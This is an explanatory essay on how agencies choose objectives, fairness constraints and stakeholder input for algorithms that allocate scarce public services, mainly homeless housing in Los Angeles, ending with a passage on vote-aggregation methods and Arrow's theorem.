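# Deciding What a Public-Service Matching System Should Optimise When Stakeholders Disagree

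## What a public-service matching system has to be told to optimise

A matching system is a procedure, computerised or not, that assigns people to scarce places, goods or services. Public agencies use such systems to allocate subsidised housing, donor organs, school places and donated food. Agencies don't use price to decide who gets these things, so they need another rule. The rule might favour the people in greatest need, those who would gain most, or those who have waited longest.

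People with a stake in the matching rule tend to disagree about it. They include clients, who seek or receive the service; former clients; providers, such as shelters, caseworkers and hospitals; and policymakers, who have formal influence over the rules. A design property is anything they might require of the system, such as more exits from homelessness, equal rates by race or a known place in the queue. People have to list these properties before software can search for the assignment that best meets them.

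Housing for homeless people in Los Angeles is a good first case because the shortage is severe, the old rule has well-known faults, and researchers have published a replacement in enough detail to show which parts rest on data and which on judgement.

### Housing in Los Angeles

Wagner (2026) reported for the news site LAist that more than 72,000 people are homeless in Los Angeles County on any given night. Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025), in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, count 22,266 permanent housing units in 2024, most of them already occupied. Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, put that year's figure at about 28,600. How often units become vacant matters more than either total, because only vacant units can be assigned. In the records that Tang and colleagues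 used for 2015 to 2017, permanent supportive housing was available for about 9 of every 100 people assessed, and a short-term rent subsidy for another 14.

Permanent supportive housing is a subsidised home that comes with services such as case management, and the tenant can stay indefinitely. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), a joint city and county agency, describes it in *Pathways to Permanent Housing* as the most comprehensive support on offer, for people with significant service needs. Rapid re-housing is a short-term rent subsidy. People who get neither receive only services, such as street outreach or a shelter bed.

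The federal housing department, HUD, requires communities to prioritise people by vulnerability. Each region pools its housing and funding through a body called a Continuum of Care, and its providers use a shared process, the Coordinated Entry System, to assess people and connect them to housing. For years, Los Angeles ranked people using the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), the best-known triage tool in US homeless services. People answer 35 questions about their housing history, risks, daily functioning and wellness, and receive a score from 0 to 17 that helps decide whom to serve first. OrgCode, the consultancy behind the tool, recommended supportive housing for scores of 8 and above, rapid re-housing for 4 to 7, and only services for scores below 4.

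The score has drawn serious criticism. White clients tended to score higher than non-White clients, so a queue ordered by score favoured them. Johnston and colleagues report that the score is also a poor measure of vulnerability, and its makers have repeatedly pointed out that they never meant it for matching. Some of the 13 Los Angeles policymakers Johnston and colleagues interviewed suspected that answers were inflated, because clients and caseworkers know that a high score leads to housing.

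Tang and colleagues also object that, even if the score were unbiased, its cut-offs are not based on data about what housing does for people or how often units become available. With a threshold of 8, more people can therefore qualify for supportive housing than there are homes, and a vulnerability score does not measure how much a home would help. LAHSA now uses the score to decide eligibility but no longer to order the queue, and researchers have since redesigned the questionnaire.

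Staff never matched people to housing by score alone. In each of the county's eight Service Planning Areas, a few staff known as matchers filled vacancies one at a time, considering the score, what the caseworker told them and the unit's entry conditions. Some units take only veterans or people with HIV/AIDS because of how they are funded. In July 2024 LAHSA centralised matching for permanent supportive housing to streamline the process and make it more transparent.

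Control has been shifting since then. The county's Board of Supervisors voted in April 2025 to create a county homelessness department, which opened on 1 January 2026 (LA County Homeless Services and Housing fact sheet). In July the department began directly administering the county programme money that LAHSA had handled (LA County Homeless Services and Housing, *LA County Completes Homeless Services Contract Transition*, 2026). Meanwhile, on 11 June, HUD announced an immediate suspension of funding to LAHSA (LAHSA, *Impacts of Federal Funding Cuts to the Los Angeles Homeless Services System*, 2026). A legal challenge followed, and in late October a judge was still keeping the suspension on hold (Schrank, *Judge keeps Trump suspension of LAHSA on hold*, 2026).

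After an appeals ruling in September, LAHSA was expected to remain the lead agency for 2026 (*LAHSA to Remain as Lead Agency for LA Continuum of Care*, 2026), but its board had already voted not to apply to continue in the role (*LAHSA Declines to Continue in Key Roles for LA Region*, 2026). On 26 October the members of the Continuum of Care voted to give the county the Coordinated Entry System and the client database behind it, so the county will take over matching from LAHSA.

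The city had wanted those two roles for itself. *LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead* (2026) reports that Mayor Karen Bass and some council members argued that the city needed more say over who gets a place in its housing programmes. City officials backed the county's bid after the two governments reached an agreement that, according to a county supervisor, covered data sharing and housing placement priorities. A matching algorithm needs such priorities as input.

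### The algorithm, step by step

A matching system's objective is the quantity it maximises, and its constraints are the conditions it must meet while doing so. In Tang and colleagues' proposal, the objective is the share of people who leave homelessness and do not return, and the basic constraint is that the system cannot hand out more housing than becomes available.

1. Statistical models, fitted to past records, estimate each person's chance of leaving homelessness under every option: no housing, rapid re-housing, and two forms of permanent supportive housing.
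2. A calculation over the same records gives each resource a price. The price has nothing to do with money. It is an opportunity cost, roughly the improvement that other people forgo when one more unit goes to this person, and it rises with scarcity.
3. The system subtracts the price of each resource from the person's estimated chance under that resource, and places the person in the queue where the difference is largest. If "no housing" comes out on top, the person gets services only.
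4. When a unit comes free, it goes to whoever has waited longest in the queue for that type.

A person with characteristics *x* joins the queue *t* with the highest value of *m*ₜ(*x*) − *μ*ₜ, where *m*ₜ(*x*) is their estimated chance of success and *μ*ₜ is that queue's price.

In an invented example, the system subtracts 4 percentage points from a client's chance of leaving homelessness with rapid re-housing and 20 from their chance with supportive housing. One client has a 55% chance with services alone, 65% with rapid re-housing and 80% with supportive housing. After subtraction these become 55, 61 and 60, so the client joins the queue for rapid re-housing, even though supportive housing would help them more. Another client's chances of 30%, 35% and 70% become 30, 31 and 50, so that client joins the queue for supportive housing.

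Tang and colleagues tried the method on records of 63,764 people assessed between 2015 and 2019, using the first three years to fit the models and the last two to test the rule. An estimated 59.46% of people had a good outcome under the matches staff actually made, compared with 62.53% under the algorithm. This is a relative gain of 5.16%, or roughly 500 more people leaving homelessness each year. Johnston and colleagues, who showed policymakers results adapted from the same work, reported a smaller gain of 2%, or 300 clients. Both estimates are for a county with tens of thousands of people on the street or in shelters.

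In the same test, the estimated rate of good outcomes would have been 54.25% if nobody had been housed, and 63.45% if the algorithm had known exactly who would arrive and how each person would fare. Matching could therefore add at most 9.2 points, of which the human matchers achieved 5.2 and the algorithm 8.3. Any further gain would require more homes.

These are estimates, because nobody can observe how a person would have fared with a different resource. They assume that the records contain everything relevant that caseworkers knew when they made their decisions. They also assume that matchers would follow every recommendation, which policymakers who want a human in charge would not ask them to do.

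### Where the value choices sit

Step 1 is mostly factual, because a model's estimate of someone's chances can be right or wrong, and better data would improve it. The prices in step 2 then follow by arithmetic from the estimates, the supply of housing and the objective. The judgement is in choosing the objective and the constraints. Changing either changes the prices, and therefore which queue people join.

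The Los Angeles database does not directly record returns to homelessness, so Tang and colleagues built a substitute measure after talking to matchers and case managers. They count a person as a success if there is no new enrolment in an emergency shelter, a "safe haven" or street outreach within two years. Someone who moves to another county and sleeps in a car there also counts as a success. This may partly explain why more than half of people "succeed" with no housing at all. USC CAIS's *Housing Allocation for Homeless Persons*, a page from the research centre where most of the team works, proposed judging efficiency instead by how long people wait and how long they stay housed. A rule designed to shorten waits could pick different people from one designed to reduce returns.

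The objective also gives each person's outcome the same weight, where a weight is a number that sets how much one attribute, result or group counts relative to the others. An agency could decide that an exit by someone at high risk of dying on the street should count double, which would be in keeping with HUD's instruction to put the most vulnerable first. A rule that maximises exits could in principle pass over very vulnerable people whom housing helps little. This did not happen in the Los Angeles data, because the most vulnerable people also tended to benefit most. A locality whose data did not show this pattern would have to choose between maximising exits and putting the most vulnerable first.

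A matching system also has to be told how much worse off it may make any one household. Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, used records from another large US metropolitan area, where eligible households had received services first come, first served. They looked for the assignment that would minimise returns to the homeless system within two years. Under that assignment, the predicted number of returning households fell from 2,855 to 2,611, but 21% of households got a service that raised their own predicted risk of returning. They then added a constraint that no household's risk could rise by more than 5 percentage points. In that city, the constraint changed the predicted total only a little, but someone still had to decide how much extra risk was acceptable.

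The order of each queue is itself a design choice. In the Los Angeles proposal, the person who has waited longest in a queue comes first, even if someone behind them has a more urgent case. The designers also ruled out policies that treat two people with identical records differently, reasoning that neither policymakers nor clients would find this fair.

### Equal shares or equal results

In Los Angeles, the choice of constraint has drawn most attention over race. A LAHSA committee reported in 2018 that Black people made up 9% of the county's population and 40% of its homeless population. It found that Black clients received housing at about the same rate as others but returned to homelessness more often. The system therefore treated them about equally if equality is measured by who receives housing, but not if it is measured by who returns to homelessness.

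Allocation parity means that each group receives the resource at the same rate, while outcome parity means that each group achieves the desired outcome, here leaving homelessness, at the same rate. The outcome rate counts everyone in the group, whether or not they received housing, so it reflects people's existing disadvantages as well as the effects of the housing system.

Suppose two groups of 100 people share 100 housing units. In group 1, 40% of people would leave homelessness without a unit and 80% would with one. In group 2, the rates are 20% and 60%. A unit therefore adds 40 percentage points in both groups, but group 2 starts from a lower rate.

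| Rule | Units to group 1 | Units to group 2 | Exits in group 1 | Exits in group 2 | Total exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation parity | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Outcome parity | 25 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

With equal shares, 40 of the 50 people in group 1 who have a unit leave, as do 20 of the 50 who don't. That makes 60 exits, compared with 40 in group 2 by the same calculation. To bring both groups to 50 exits, the agency has to give group 2 three times as many units as group 1.

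Both rows total 100 exits, as would any other split. An agency that aims only to maximise exits has no reason to prefer either row, so the fairness constraint alone determines the split.

If a unit instead raises group 2's exit rate only from 20% to 40%, the objective conflicts with both constraints. Giving all 100 units to group 1 then produces the most exits, with 80 in group 1 and 20 in group 2, for a total of 100. Allocation parity produces 60 and 30, for a total of 90. Outcome parity requires giving every unit to group 2 and none to group 1, which produces 40 exits in each group. The total is then 80, which is 20 fewer than the maximum.

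Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, proved how rarely the two kinds of parity can hold together. In their model each person either gets a unit or does not, the outcome is either good or bad, and a unit on average helps, or at least does not harm, people of every description. The agency controls who gets a unit and cannot change how well the units work. Under those conditions, a system satisfies both parities only if, for every pair of groups:

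*share of people who get a unit* × (*effect in group 2* − *effect in group 1*) = *exit rate without a unit in group 1* − *exit rate without a unit in group 2*

So the group that starts behind must benefit more from housing, by exactly enough to close the gap. In the first version of the example the effects are equal, so the left side is zero while the right side is 20 points. For both parities to hold with 50 units per 100 people, a unit would have to raise group 2's chance of exit by 80 points, from 20% to 100%. With fewer units the required effect would be even larger, which is impossible.

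The equation uses the average effect across each whole group. An agency that selects the people within each group who would gain most has a little more room to equalise outcomes, because the relevant effect is then the effect on those who actually receive a unit. Jo and colleagues find that policies using information about treatment effects can narrow the gap in outcomes further than those using a risk score alone. Even a perfectly calibrated vulnerability score would usually leave outcomes unequal. In general, outcome parity requires a rule that explicitly considers group membership, which is prohibited as discrimination in many sensitive settings.

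Outcome parity alone can also be impossible to achieve. In the original example, bringing group 2 level with group 1 takes 50 units, all for group 2. At the rate of supply in the Los Angeles records, there would be about 46 housing places of all kinds for 200 people.

The conflict looks milder in the actual Los Angeles data. Tang and colleagues ran versions of their algorithm with fairness constraints by race, which barely reduced the rate of good outcomes. The rate was 62.51% with a constraint on allocation and 62.53% with one on outcomes, and the version with the allocation constraint also met the outcome condition. But these constraints were looser than parity, since they required only that each minority group do at least as well as White clients. On outcomes, the old human matching already met that standard. This is compatible with the committee's finding because the committee was concerned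 with a narrower group: Black tenants of supportive housing who became homeless again. The test included everyone assessed, housed or not. An agency that writes "equal outcomes by race" into its rules therefore still has to specify whether it means among everyone assessed or only among those housed.

An agency cannot determine from more data whether a 50/50 split is fairer than 25/75, and the policymakers who saw both versions of the Los Angeles algorithm did not agree on one. If the agency wants its rule to reflect the views of the people concerned, it has three tasks, the first of which is to decide whom to ask. LA County Homeless Services and Housing's *Community Design Session Report* (2025) describes two-day workshops on the design of the county's new department, held in all eight of its planning areas in autumn 2025. Holding workshops on a department's design is very different from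 holding a vote on who gets a flat.

It must also decide how to ask, because a person who would give the next unit to the worse-off of two clients may still object to the 25/75 split that results from many such decisions. It must then combine the answers. If half the people consulted want equal shares and half want equal results, averaging their preferred splits gives 37.5 units to group 1 and 62.5 to group 2. This produces 55 exits in one group and 45 in the other, so neither the shares nor the results are equal.

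## Which groups should have a say, and on what grounds

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) distinguishes three decisions, which he calls standing (whose views count in the design), measurement (how to ask people for their views) and aggregation (how to combine their answers). He argues that designers cannot avoid ethical choices by building a system that follows society's views, because society has many possible aggregate views and the designer has to pick one.

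Suppose an agency is deciding whether its next housing units should go to families with children or to single adults with serious illnesses. It will probably hear one answer from parents in a family shelter and another from nurses who discharge patients to the street, so its choice of whom to ask largely determines the result. The way it measures their preferences matters too. A caseworker may say in a survey that the most vulnerable people should come first, yet mostly refer people who have their papers in order and can move in immediately. Both the survey and the referrals are evidence of what she wants. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist whose fast driving conflicts with his stated values. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The estimates ranged from −6%, which means valuing the future above the present, to infinity, which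 means not valuing the future at all, and Baum attributes much of the spread to differences in method.

The agency can't leave participants to settle these questions among themselves, because someone has to choose the first participants. For example, women in the United States gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Consulting people does not spare designers from thinking about ethics, as Baum's argument shows, though some hope it will. Others consult because they expect a crowd to choose better than an individual, but judging that requires a standard that doesn't come from the crowd. If the standard is fewer returns to homelessness, consultation may help an agency find out which services achieve it, but cannot show that it is the right standard. The procedural reason, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, still supports consultation, though less strongly.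 The agency must still justify separately its choice of whom to count.

### Who counts as affected

Political philosophers call a strong version of this idea the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. It explains why clients have a claim even though they hold no office and have no professional training.

Taken literally, the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say includes almost everybody. A housing rule in Los Angeles affects the person who gets the flat, the people behind them in the queue, the shelter they leave, the hospital they stop visiting, their new neighbours and everyone who pays tax. The principle is also partly circular, because whether a rule affects people with HIV, for instance, depends on which rule the agency adopts, so nobody can list the affected people before the decision.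 The agency could include anyone whom any of the options might affect and give more say to those with more at stake. But someone would then have to compare a client's stake in a home with a taxpayer's stake in a few dollars, which is an ethical judgement. Baum finds the procedural sentiment admirable but thinks it gives limited guidance. The principle is more useful for noticing who is missing from a consultation than for deciding how much each person should count.

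### Policymakers, experts and providers

Elected policymakers have the most familiar claim because voters chose them and can remove them, which is not true of the participants in a workshop. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), a critical review of public participation in AI projects, defends this claim even though it supports more participation. It argues that participation exercises run by private firms or parallel bodies cannot replace democratic politics, in which citizens have rights and decision-makers answer to them.

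Policymakers are usually criticised for being too far from the service, which is a good reason for them to take advice before they decide but doesn't give their advisers the authority to decide. A county supervisor may never have watched a matcher fill a vacancy. Voters also choose supervisors on dozens of issues at once, so an election result doesn't show how voters want the queue ordered. In Los Angeles, there are several mandates, because federal, county and city officials each answer to a different electorate.

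Some people would rather have experts or the law set the objective than leave it to politics, and the history of dialysis gives them some support. In Seattle in the 1960s, a largely lay committee decided which kidney patients would get treatment. Das (2021) cites the committee in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* as a warning to anyone who wants a system to learn from people's preferences, because its members relied heavily on social worth, which they judged largely by economic status. A clinical score would at least have left out patients' income.

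But expertise answers only part of the question. A statistician can estimate which of two clients a unit would help more, but statistical training does not determine how much it should matter that the other client is closer to death. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral aggregation, which combines different values, from social aggregation, which combines different people's views. An expert who sets the objective alone does not need social aggregation but must still weigh exits against urgency or equality.

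Law is similarly limited because it rules out some options but often leaves several open. A community can follow HUD's instruction to put vulnerable people first and still disagree about who counts as vulnerable. Kube, Das and Fowler, in *Community- and Data-Driven Homelessness Prevention and Service Delivery*, give the example of serving homeless infants before homeless elderly people, a preference that assessment data cannot justify without a judgement about values.

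Providers claim a say because they know things that the database omits. Kube and colleagues tested some local knowledge of this kind in St. Louis, using the records of 10,043 households. Working with community partners, they first recorded their expectations that households with several health or addiction problems would do best in transitional housing, which offers up to two years of shared accommodation with social services, and that families with children would do best in short-term rentals. The statistical estimates supported both expectations. Transitional housing lowered the first group's chance of returning to the system within two years by about 6 percentage points compared with short-term rentals. For families without such problems, short-term rentals lowered it by about 3 points compared with transitional housing. The team had also expected households with mental health problems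 to do best in transitional housing, but they did relatively worse there, so the team removed mental health from its definition of the first group. Practical knowledge of what works is therefore worth having, and an agency with decent records can check it.

The worry about giving providers a say is that they have an interest in taking easy cases, such as clients who keep appointments and improve a programme's success rate. Bacalao, in *The Hunger Games of Homeless Services*, calls this charge a stereotype that supporters of centralised matching used against the older first-come, first-served system. She works for a San Francisco provider and co-chairs an association of providers, so she isn't neutral either.

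Providers can distort a rule while acting in good faith. Alvin Roth's (1993) review of Jon Elster's book *Local Justice* describes US transplant rules that gave patients credit for time on the waiting list. Doctors began to list fetuses so that the babies would already have waiting time at birth. The doctors were doing their best for their own patients, at the expense of other doctors' patients. This is a reason to consult providers about general rules while limiting their control over where their own clients stand in the queue. That limit doesn't remove the problem entirely, since an organisation that runs short-term rentals still gains from any rule that sends more people to them.

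### Current and former clients

No group has more at stake than the people now waiting, and by the procedural argument none has a better claim to a say. But they compete with one another for the same homes, so parents have a reason to favour priority for families, while people who have waited for years have a reason to favour priority by waiting time.

Self-interest is not a reason to exclude clients, because it would also exclude providers and taxpayers. It skews a consultation most when one kind of client dominates. An agency can recruit clients from several groups and look at each group's answers separately. It can also ask about a rule that would take effect only after it has dealt with all current applicants, so no respondent can expect to move up the queue.

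A harder difficulty is that people's wishes depend on what they have learned to expect. Someone who has spent ten years in tents and crowded shelters may ask for a locker and a bed behind a door because they no longer think a flat is possible. Philosophers call a wish that has adjusted to deprivation in this way an adaptive preference. An agency that takes such answers at face value may give least to those who have gone without longest. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, describes social choice theory as one of a family of views in which politics is a compromise between private interests that are taken as given. On that approach, it doesn't matter why a person wants so little.

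One correction is to work out what people would want if they were well informed and had time to reflect, which philosophers call an idealised preference. Baum doubts that this reliably gives better answers. Reflection can lead people to extreme conclusions, and group discussion can produce groupthink and favouritism towards one's own side. Someone also has to choose how to idealise the preferences, and an official should be very sure before overruling what a homeless man says he wants. It seems safer for the agency to explain what each kind of housing involves, take people to see a unit, introduce them to a tenant, and then ask again what they want.

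Former clients can help here because they have experienced both the wait for housing and the placement itself. They know whether the case manager turned up and whether the building was safe, and most of them are no longer competing for the next vacancy. But those who lost their housing are harder to find. Suppose an agency housed 100 people, and 70 are still housed while 30 are back on the street. If it reaches 60 of the 70 but only 5 of the 30, then 92% of the answers come from people for whom housing worked. The agency will hear too little about the failed placements, which are the ones it most needs to understand.

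To correct for this, it can sample from the list of everyone it placed, search hardest for those who left, and give more weight to the answers of the few it finds. That helps only if those few resemble the people it can't find. Former clients' knowledge also goes out of date. A person who got a home in Los Angeles in 2016 went through a different queue from the one people join now.

### People the service never reaches, and taxpayers

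An invitation to take part always leaves some people out. Birhane and colleagues observe that these are typically the worst-off: people who read poorly, have no time to look for opportunities, or don't know anyone who would tell them. In homeless services, they include people who avoid outreach workers and have never answered a triage questionnaire. A rule about whom to assess matters more to them than to people already in the database. People who will become homeless next year can't be reached either, because they don't yet know the rule concerns them.

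Someone has to speak for these people, which Baum calls measurement by proxy. Choosing the proxy is another decision about standing, and powerful people have abused it. Birhane and colleagues recount how British colonial administrators in 1920s Africa ruled through local chiefs and presented this as participation. They also warn that talk of a "community" can hide differences in power among its members. An outreach worker may be a reasonable proxy for the people in one encampment. If some of them later agree to talk, the agency can compare their answers with what the outreach worker said for them. If they refuse, the agency shouldn't count their silence as agreement, because refusal can be a form of protest.

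Taxpayers pay for the homes, and Baum illustrates the procedural argument with the slogan "no taxation without representation". But they can already vote for the officials who set the budget, so a separate say over the matching rule would in effect count them twice. The Seattle committee also shows how outsiders may judge people who need help. Taxpayers have a stronger claim to a say on how much to spend, and whether the spending works, than on who gets a particular flat. Taxpayers and recipients also overlap, since homeless people pay sales tax and some taxpayers will one day need the service.

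The general public has a further stake in who comes first. Das notes that transplant systems commonly give priority to the sickest patients, even though transplanting healthier patients earlier might produce better results overall. Passing over the sickest would make everyone feel that society could abandon them too.

None of these grounds gives an agency a way to rank the groups. Elster, in a passage quoted in Theopolis Institute's *Paradoxes of Equality* (2017), argues that when the rich, the educated and the well-born all claimed superiority, an equal vote for everyone was the only outcome that could command stable agreement. Equality is a natural fallback here too, but the agency would have to choose between equality among residents and equality among groups. Homeless people make up less than 1% of Los Angeles County's roughly ten million residents, so one vote per resident would give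 them almost no say. One vote per group would give each homeless person far more influence than each taxpayer, much as the US Senate, with two seats per state, favours the residents of small states. Either arrangement gives people a reason to try to manipulate the result. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people can manipulate the aggregate and so change the values of any system that follows it.

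### Principles that a community writes for itself

Even after an agency has decided whom to count, the question remains whether different places may reach different answers. In *Local Justice*, Elster studied how institutions admit students, choose transplant patients, lay off workers and draft soldiers. He found a great variety of principles and traced how preferences became principles, and then procedures, in particular times and places. Roth remarks that this broad subject yielded no concise set of organising principles, a point Elster himself emphasised.

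Das identifies three principles from this work that suit systems that can predict how people will fare: serve those in greatest need, those who will gain most, or those who will end up best off. In a hypothetical example, three people want one housing unit.

| Person | Chance of stable housing without the unit | Chance with the unit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| B | 30% | 75% | 45 points |
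| C | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

An agency that goes by need chooses A, one that goes by gain chooses B, and one that goes by final outcome chooses C. According to Das, most US homeless services go by need, battlefield medicine by gain, and some selective public schools by final outcome. He says none of the three is best in every situation, and institutions also use lotteries, queues and quotas.

This variety is the main argument for letting a community write its own principles. A rule that is fair for allocating school places may be unfair for allocating kidneys, and a county's choices depend on how many cheap rentals it has. Under the St. Louis rules, for example, households at risk of losing their home get one-off financial help. Among those already homeless, people with several health or addiction problems get priority for transitional housing, and families without such problems get priority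 for short-term rentals. Everyone else enters a lottery. Anyone can read these rules and check whether staff follow them.

Kube and colleagues also estimated how much efficiency would be lost under such rules. In their simulation, the share of households returning to the system fell from 27.8% under the services people actually received to 26.8% under the community's rules. An algorithm that assigned households in the most cost-effective way reached 26.2% on practically the same budget. The share was therefore about 0.6 percentage points higher under the community's rules than under the algorithm, but the rules spared families with children the disproportionate burden they bore under the algorithm's assignment.

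Local principles can also do harm, even when each looks sensible where it applies. In Elster's example, adoption agencies excluded applicants who were over forty, single or poor, and couples in which the wife had a job. The agencies could be strict when placing babies whom many couples wanted, but they applied the same tests to disabled and minority infants, which further reduced those infants' already lower chance of adoption.

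Harm can also build up across institutions. Das points out that a series of decisions, each locally just, may together create problems for one group. For example, a shelter may give priority to families, a housing programme to disabled people, and a job scheme to the young. Each rule has a decent rationale, but a single man of fifty with no diagnosed illness would get nothing from any of them. No single agency would notice, because each looks only at its own queue.

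Anti-discrimination law sets one limit on local choice. In the United States, the Fair Housing Act forbids housing discrimination on grounds including race, religion, sex, disability and family status, whatever a local workshop prefers. A preference can also exclude people without naming them. If a district favours applicants with long local ties, and landlords there turned Black families away for decades, few Black applicants will qualify.

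The need for equal treatment across districts also limits local control. If each of the eight planning areas in Los Angeles County wrote its own rule, two people with identical needs could be treated differently because they live on opposite sides of a street. *Sustainable Development and the Local Justice Framework* (Roe, 1997) argues that in environmental policy, a uniform standard is unjust in some places and creates pressure for exceptions, while many uncoordinated exceptions risk injustice overall. A workable compromise is to fix legal protections and basic eligibility for the whole region and let each area set some priorities. This is easiest where each area has its own housing. Under central matching, which Los Angeles now uses for permanent supportive housing, areas draw on one pool of homes, so a preference in one area affects applicants in the others.

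### What the design takes for granted

Even a lawful rule that a community chose for itself can leave out much of what people mean by justice. Zoë Hitzig's *The normative gap* (2019) examines economists' role in redesigning Boston's algorithm for assigning pupils to public schools. Their branch of economics, mechanism design, devises rules to achieve a given goal when people pursue their own interests. Hitzig draws on political philosophy's distinction between ideal theory, which concerns what justice requires in a society whose members follow just rules under reasonably good conditions, and non-ideal theory, which concerns what to do in an unjust society. She argues that mechanism design can put an elaborate ideal theory into practice, opening a gap between the policymakers' goals and the design's objective.

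The same gap can arise in housing. If, without help, one group leaves homelessness less often than another, a matching algorithm takes the difference as given. If discrimination by landlords caused it, a policymaker may want to compensate the worse-off group or stop the discrimination. An objective that only counts exits from homelessness includes neither aim. An outcome-parity constraint would partly serve the first, but nothing in the algorithm can stop landlords from discriminating.

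Hitzig adds that mechanism design can get in the way of moral criticism and so take a policy out of politics. A parent who thinks the school system is unjust may find that officials will discuss only the algorithm's settings. However, a published objective gives critics something specific to challenge, which they lack when a matcher fills vacancies by judgement and phone calls. This helps them only if they can understand the objective and if officials will also hear objections to what the algorithm treats as fixed.

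The number of homes is the most important of those things. Bacalao reports that San Francisco assessed 7,406 people in the 2020 fiscal year and made 1,332 housing placements. People need a minimum score for a referral, and staff raise the minimum when housing is short, so someone can qualify at one time and not at another, even if their needs haven't changed. Those who score too low go back to "problem-solving", a service that might help with an unpaid utility bill. In her view, prioritising people "helps us reorganize an empty pantry". She quotes the law professor Gary Blasi, who calls homelessness "a carpentry problem". On this view, asking clients who should come first may make matters worse, because it asks them to help ration something the public ought to provide.

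Someone will get the next vacant unit whether or not anyone has agreed on a rule, so refusing to discuss priorities leaves the choice to whoever is in charge of the list. Better matching also has some value. In the St. Louis simulation, the most cost-effective assignment cut returns by 1.6 points at no extra cost, and adding 25% to the budget cut them by only another 0.6 points. But that comparison doesn't refute Bacalao, because the extra money bought more of the same temporary services, and she is asking for permanent homes. Kube and colleagues concede her main point, that targeting does nothing about the lack of affordable housing behind the demand.

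Bacalao would abolish centralised matching or redesign it to show the whole need. A consultation can help show that need by letting people answer that the agency should build more housing, and by recording that answer alongside their views on who comes first. The agency can also publish how many people it assessed and did not house, which in San Francisco would have been about 6,000 in one year. The Los Angeles algorithm could supply another figure, since its price for each type of housing also estimates the value of one more unit.

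## Methods for combining conflicting views, and how the method changes the result

Once an agency has decided whom to count and collected their answers, it needs an aggregation rule to combine them. An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. An agency is choosing among three policies for ordering its housing queue. Its analysts have scored each policy from 0 to 10 on exits from homelessness, service to the most vulnerable and predictable waits. Policy A scores 9, 3 and 4, policy B scores 4, 9 and 3, and policy C scores 6 on all three.

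Four groups accept those scores but disagree about how much each criterion matters. Each group divides a total weight of 1 among the three criteria. The agency then rates a policy for each group by multiplying each score by the group's weight for that criterion and adding the results. For policymakers, policy A's total is 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.7.

| Group | Weights: exits, vulnerable, waits | A | B | C | Ranking |
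|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policymakers | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 6.0 | A, C, B |
| Providers | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 6.0 | B, C, A |
| Current clients | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 6.0 | C, A, B |
| Former clients | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 | A, C, B |

### Averaging the weights

The agency can average the four sets of weights and use the averages as if they were one person's weights. The average weight is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.375 on exits, 0.35 on the most vulnerable and 0.275 on waits. A then scores 0.375 × 9 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.275 × 4 = 5.525, B scores 5.475 and C scores 6, so C wins.

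*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) applied this idea to self-driving cars. Its data came from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors 13 dilemmas at a time and asked whom a car with failed brakes should spare. About 1.3 million people made 18 million choices. The method estimates each person's weights from their choices and averages the weights across people. An agency whose applicants change every week can use the averaged weights to rank cases that nobody was asked about.

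Averaging takes account of how strongly people feel. Providers' dislike of A lowers its average much more than ranking it last would. If every group scores one policy above another, that policy will also have the higher average. But the method treats a point on one group's scale as equal to a point on another's, and it relies on the analysts' scoring. If they had given A's waits a 6 instead of a 4, A's average would have risen to 6.075 and A would have won. Averaging can also override most groups' first choices, as it does here by selecting C, which only current clients put first.

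### Voting over the policies

An agency that distrusts the numbers can ask only for rankings. Under plurality, each group votes for its favourite, so A wins with two votes, and B and C get one each. This method is easy to explain, and a policy that more than half the voters rank first always wins. But it ignores rankings below first place, so the count would be the same if providers ranked A second instead of last.

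The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0.

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymakers | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Providers | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Current clients | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Former clients | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 5 |

A and C tie. Borda assumes that the step from first to second place matters as much as the step from second to third, and that both steps mean the same to every group. It favours options that many people find acceptable, and can choose one over the majority's first choice. If three of the five groups ranked the policies A, C, B and the other two ranked them C, B, A, C would win by 7 points to 6, although most groups had put A first.

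*Computational Perspectives on Democracy* (Kahng, 2021) finds that Borda is also robust to errors in the rankings, unlike rules that follow head-to-head majorities. This robustness matters when software predicts how people would rank cases they haven't seen. The thesis also describes a food-donation system that uses Borda.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century that, when people may rank three or more options in any order, any rule for combining their rankings into a group ranking must make one person a dictator if it meets two modest demands. A dictator's strict preferences become the group's, whatever anyone else thinks. The first demand is that if everyone prefers X to Y, the group does too. The second is that the group's order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, wherever they put Z.

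Plurality fails the demand that a third option, Z, not affect how two others are ranked. If the agency drops policy B, providers switch their vote to C, and A's lead becomes a 2–2 tie, although nobody has changed their mind about A and C. Head-to-head votes meet that demand but can produce a cycle. If one group ranks the policies A > C > B, another B > A > C, and a third C > B > A, then a majority prefers A to C, C to B, and B to A.

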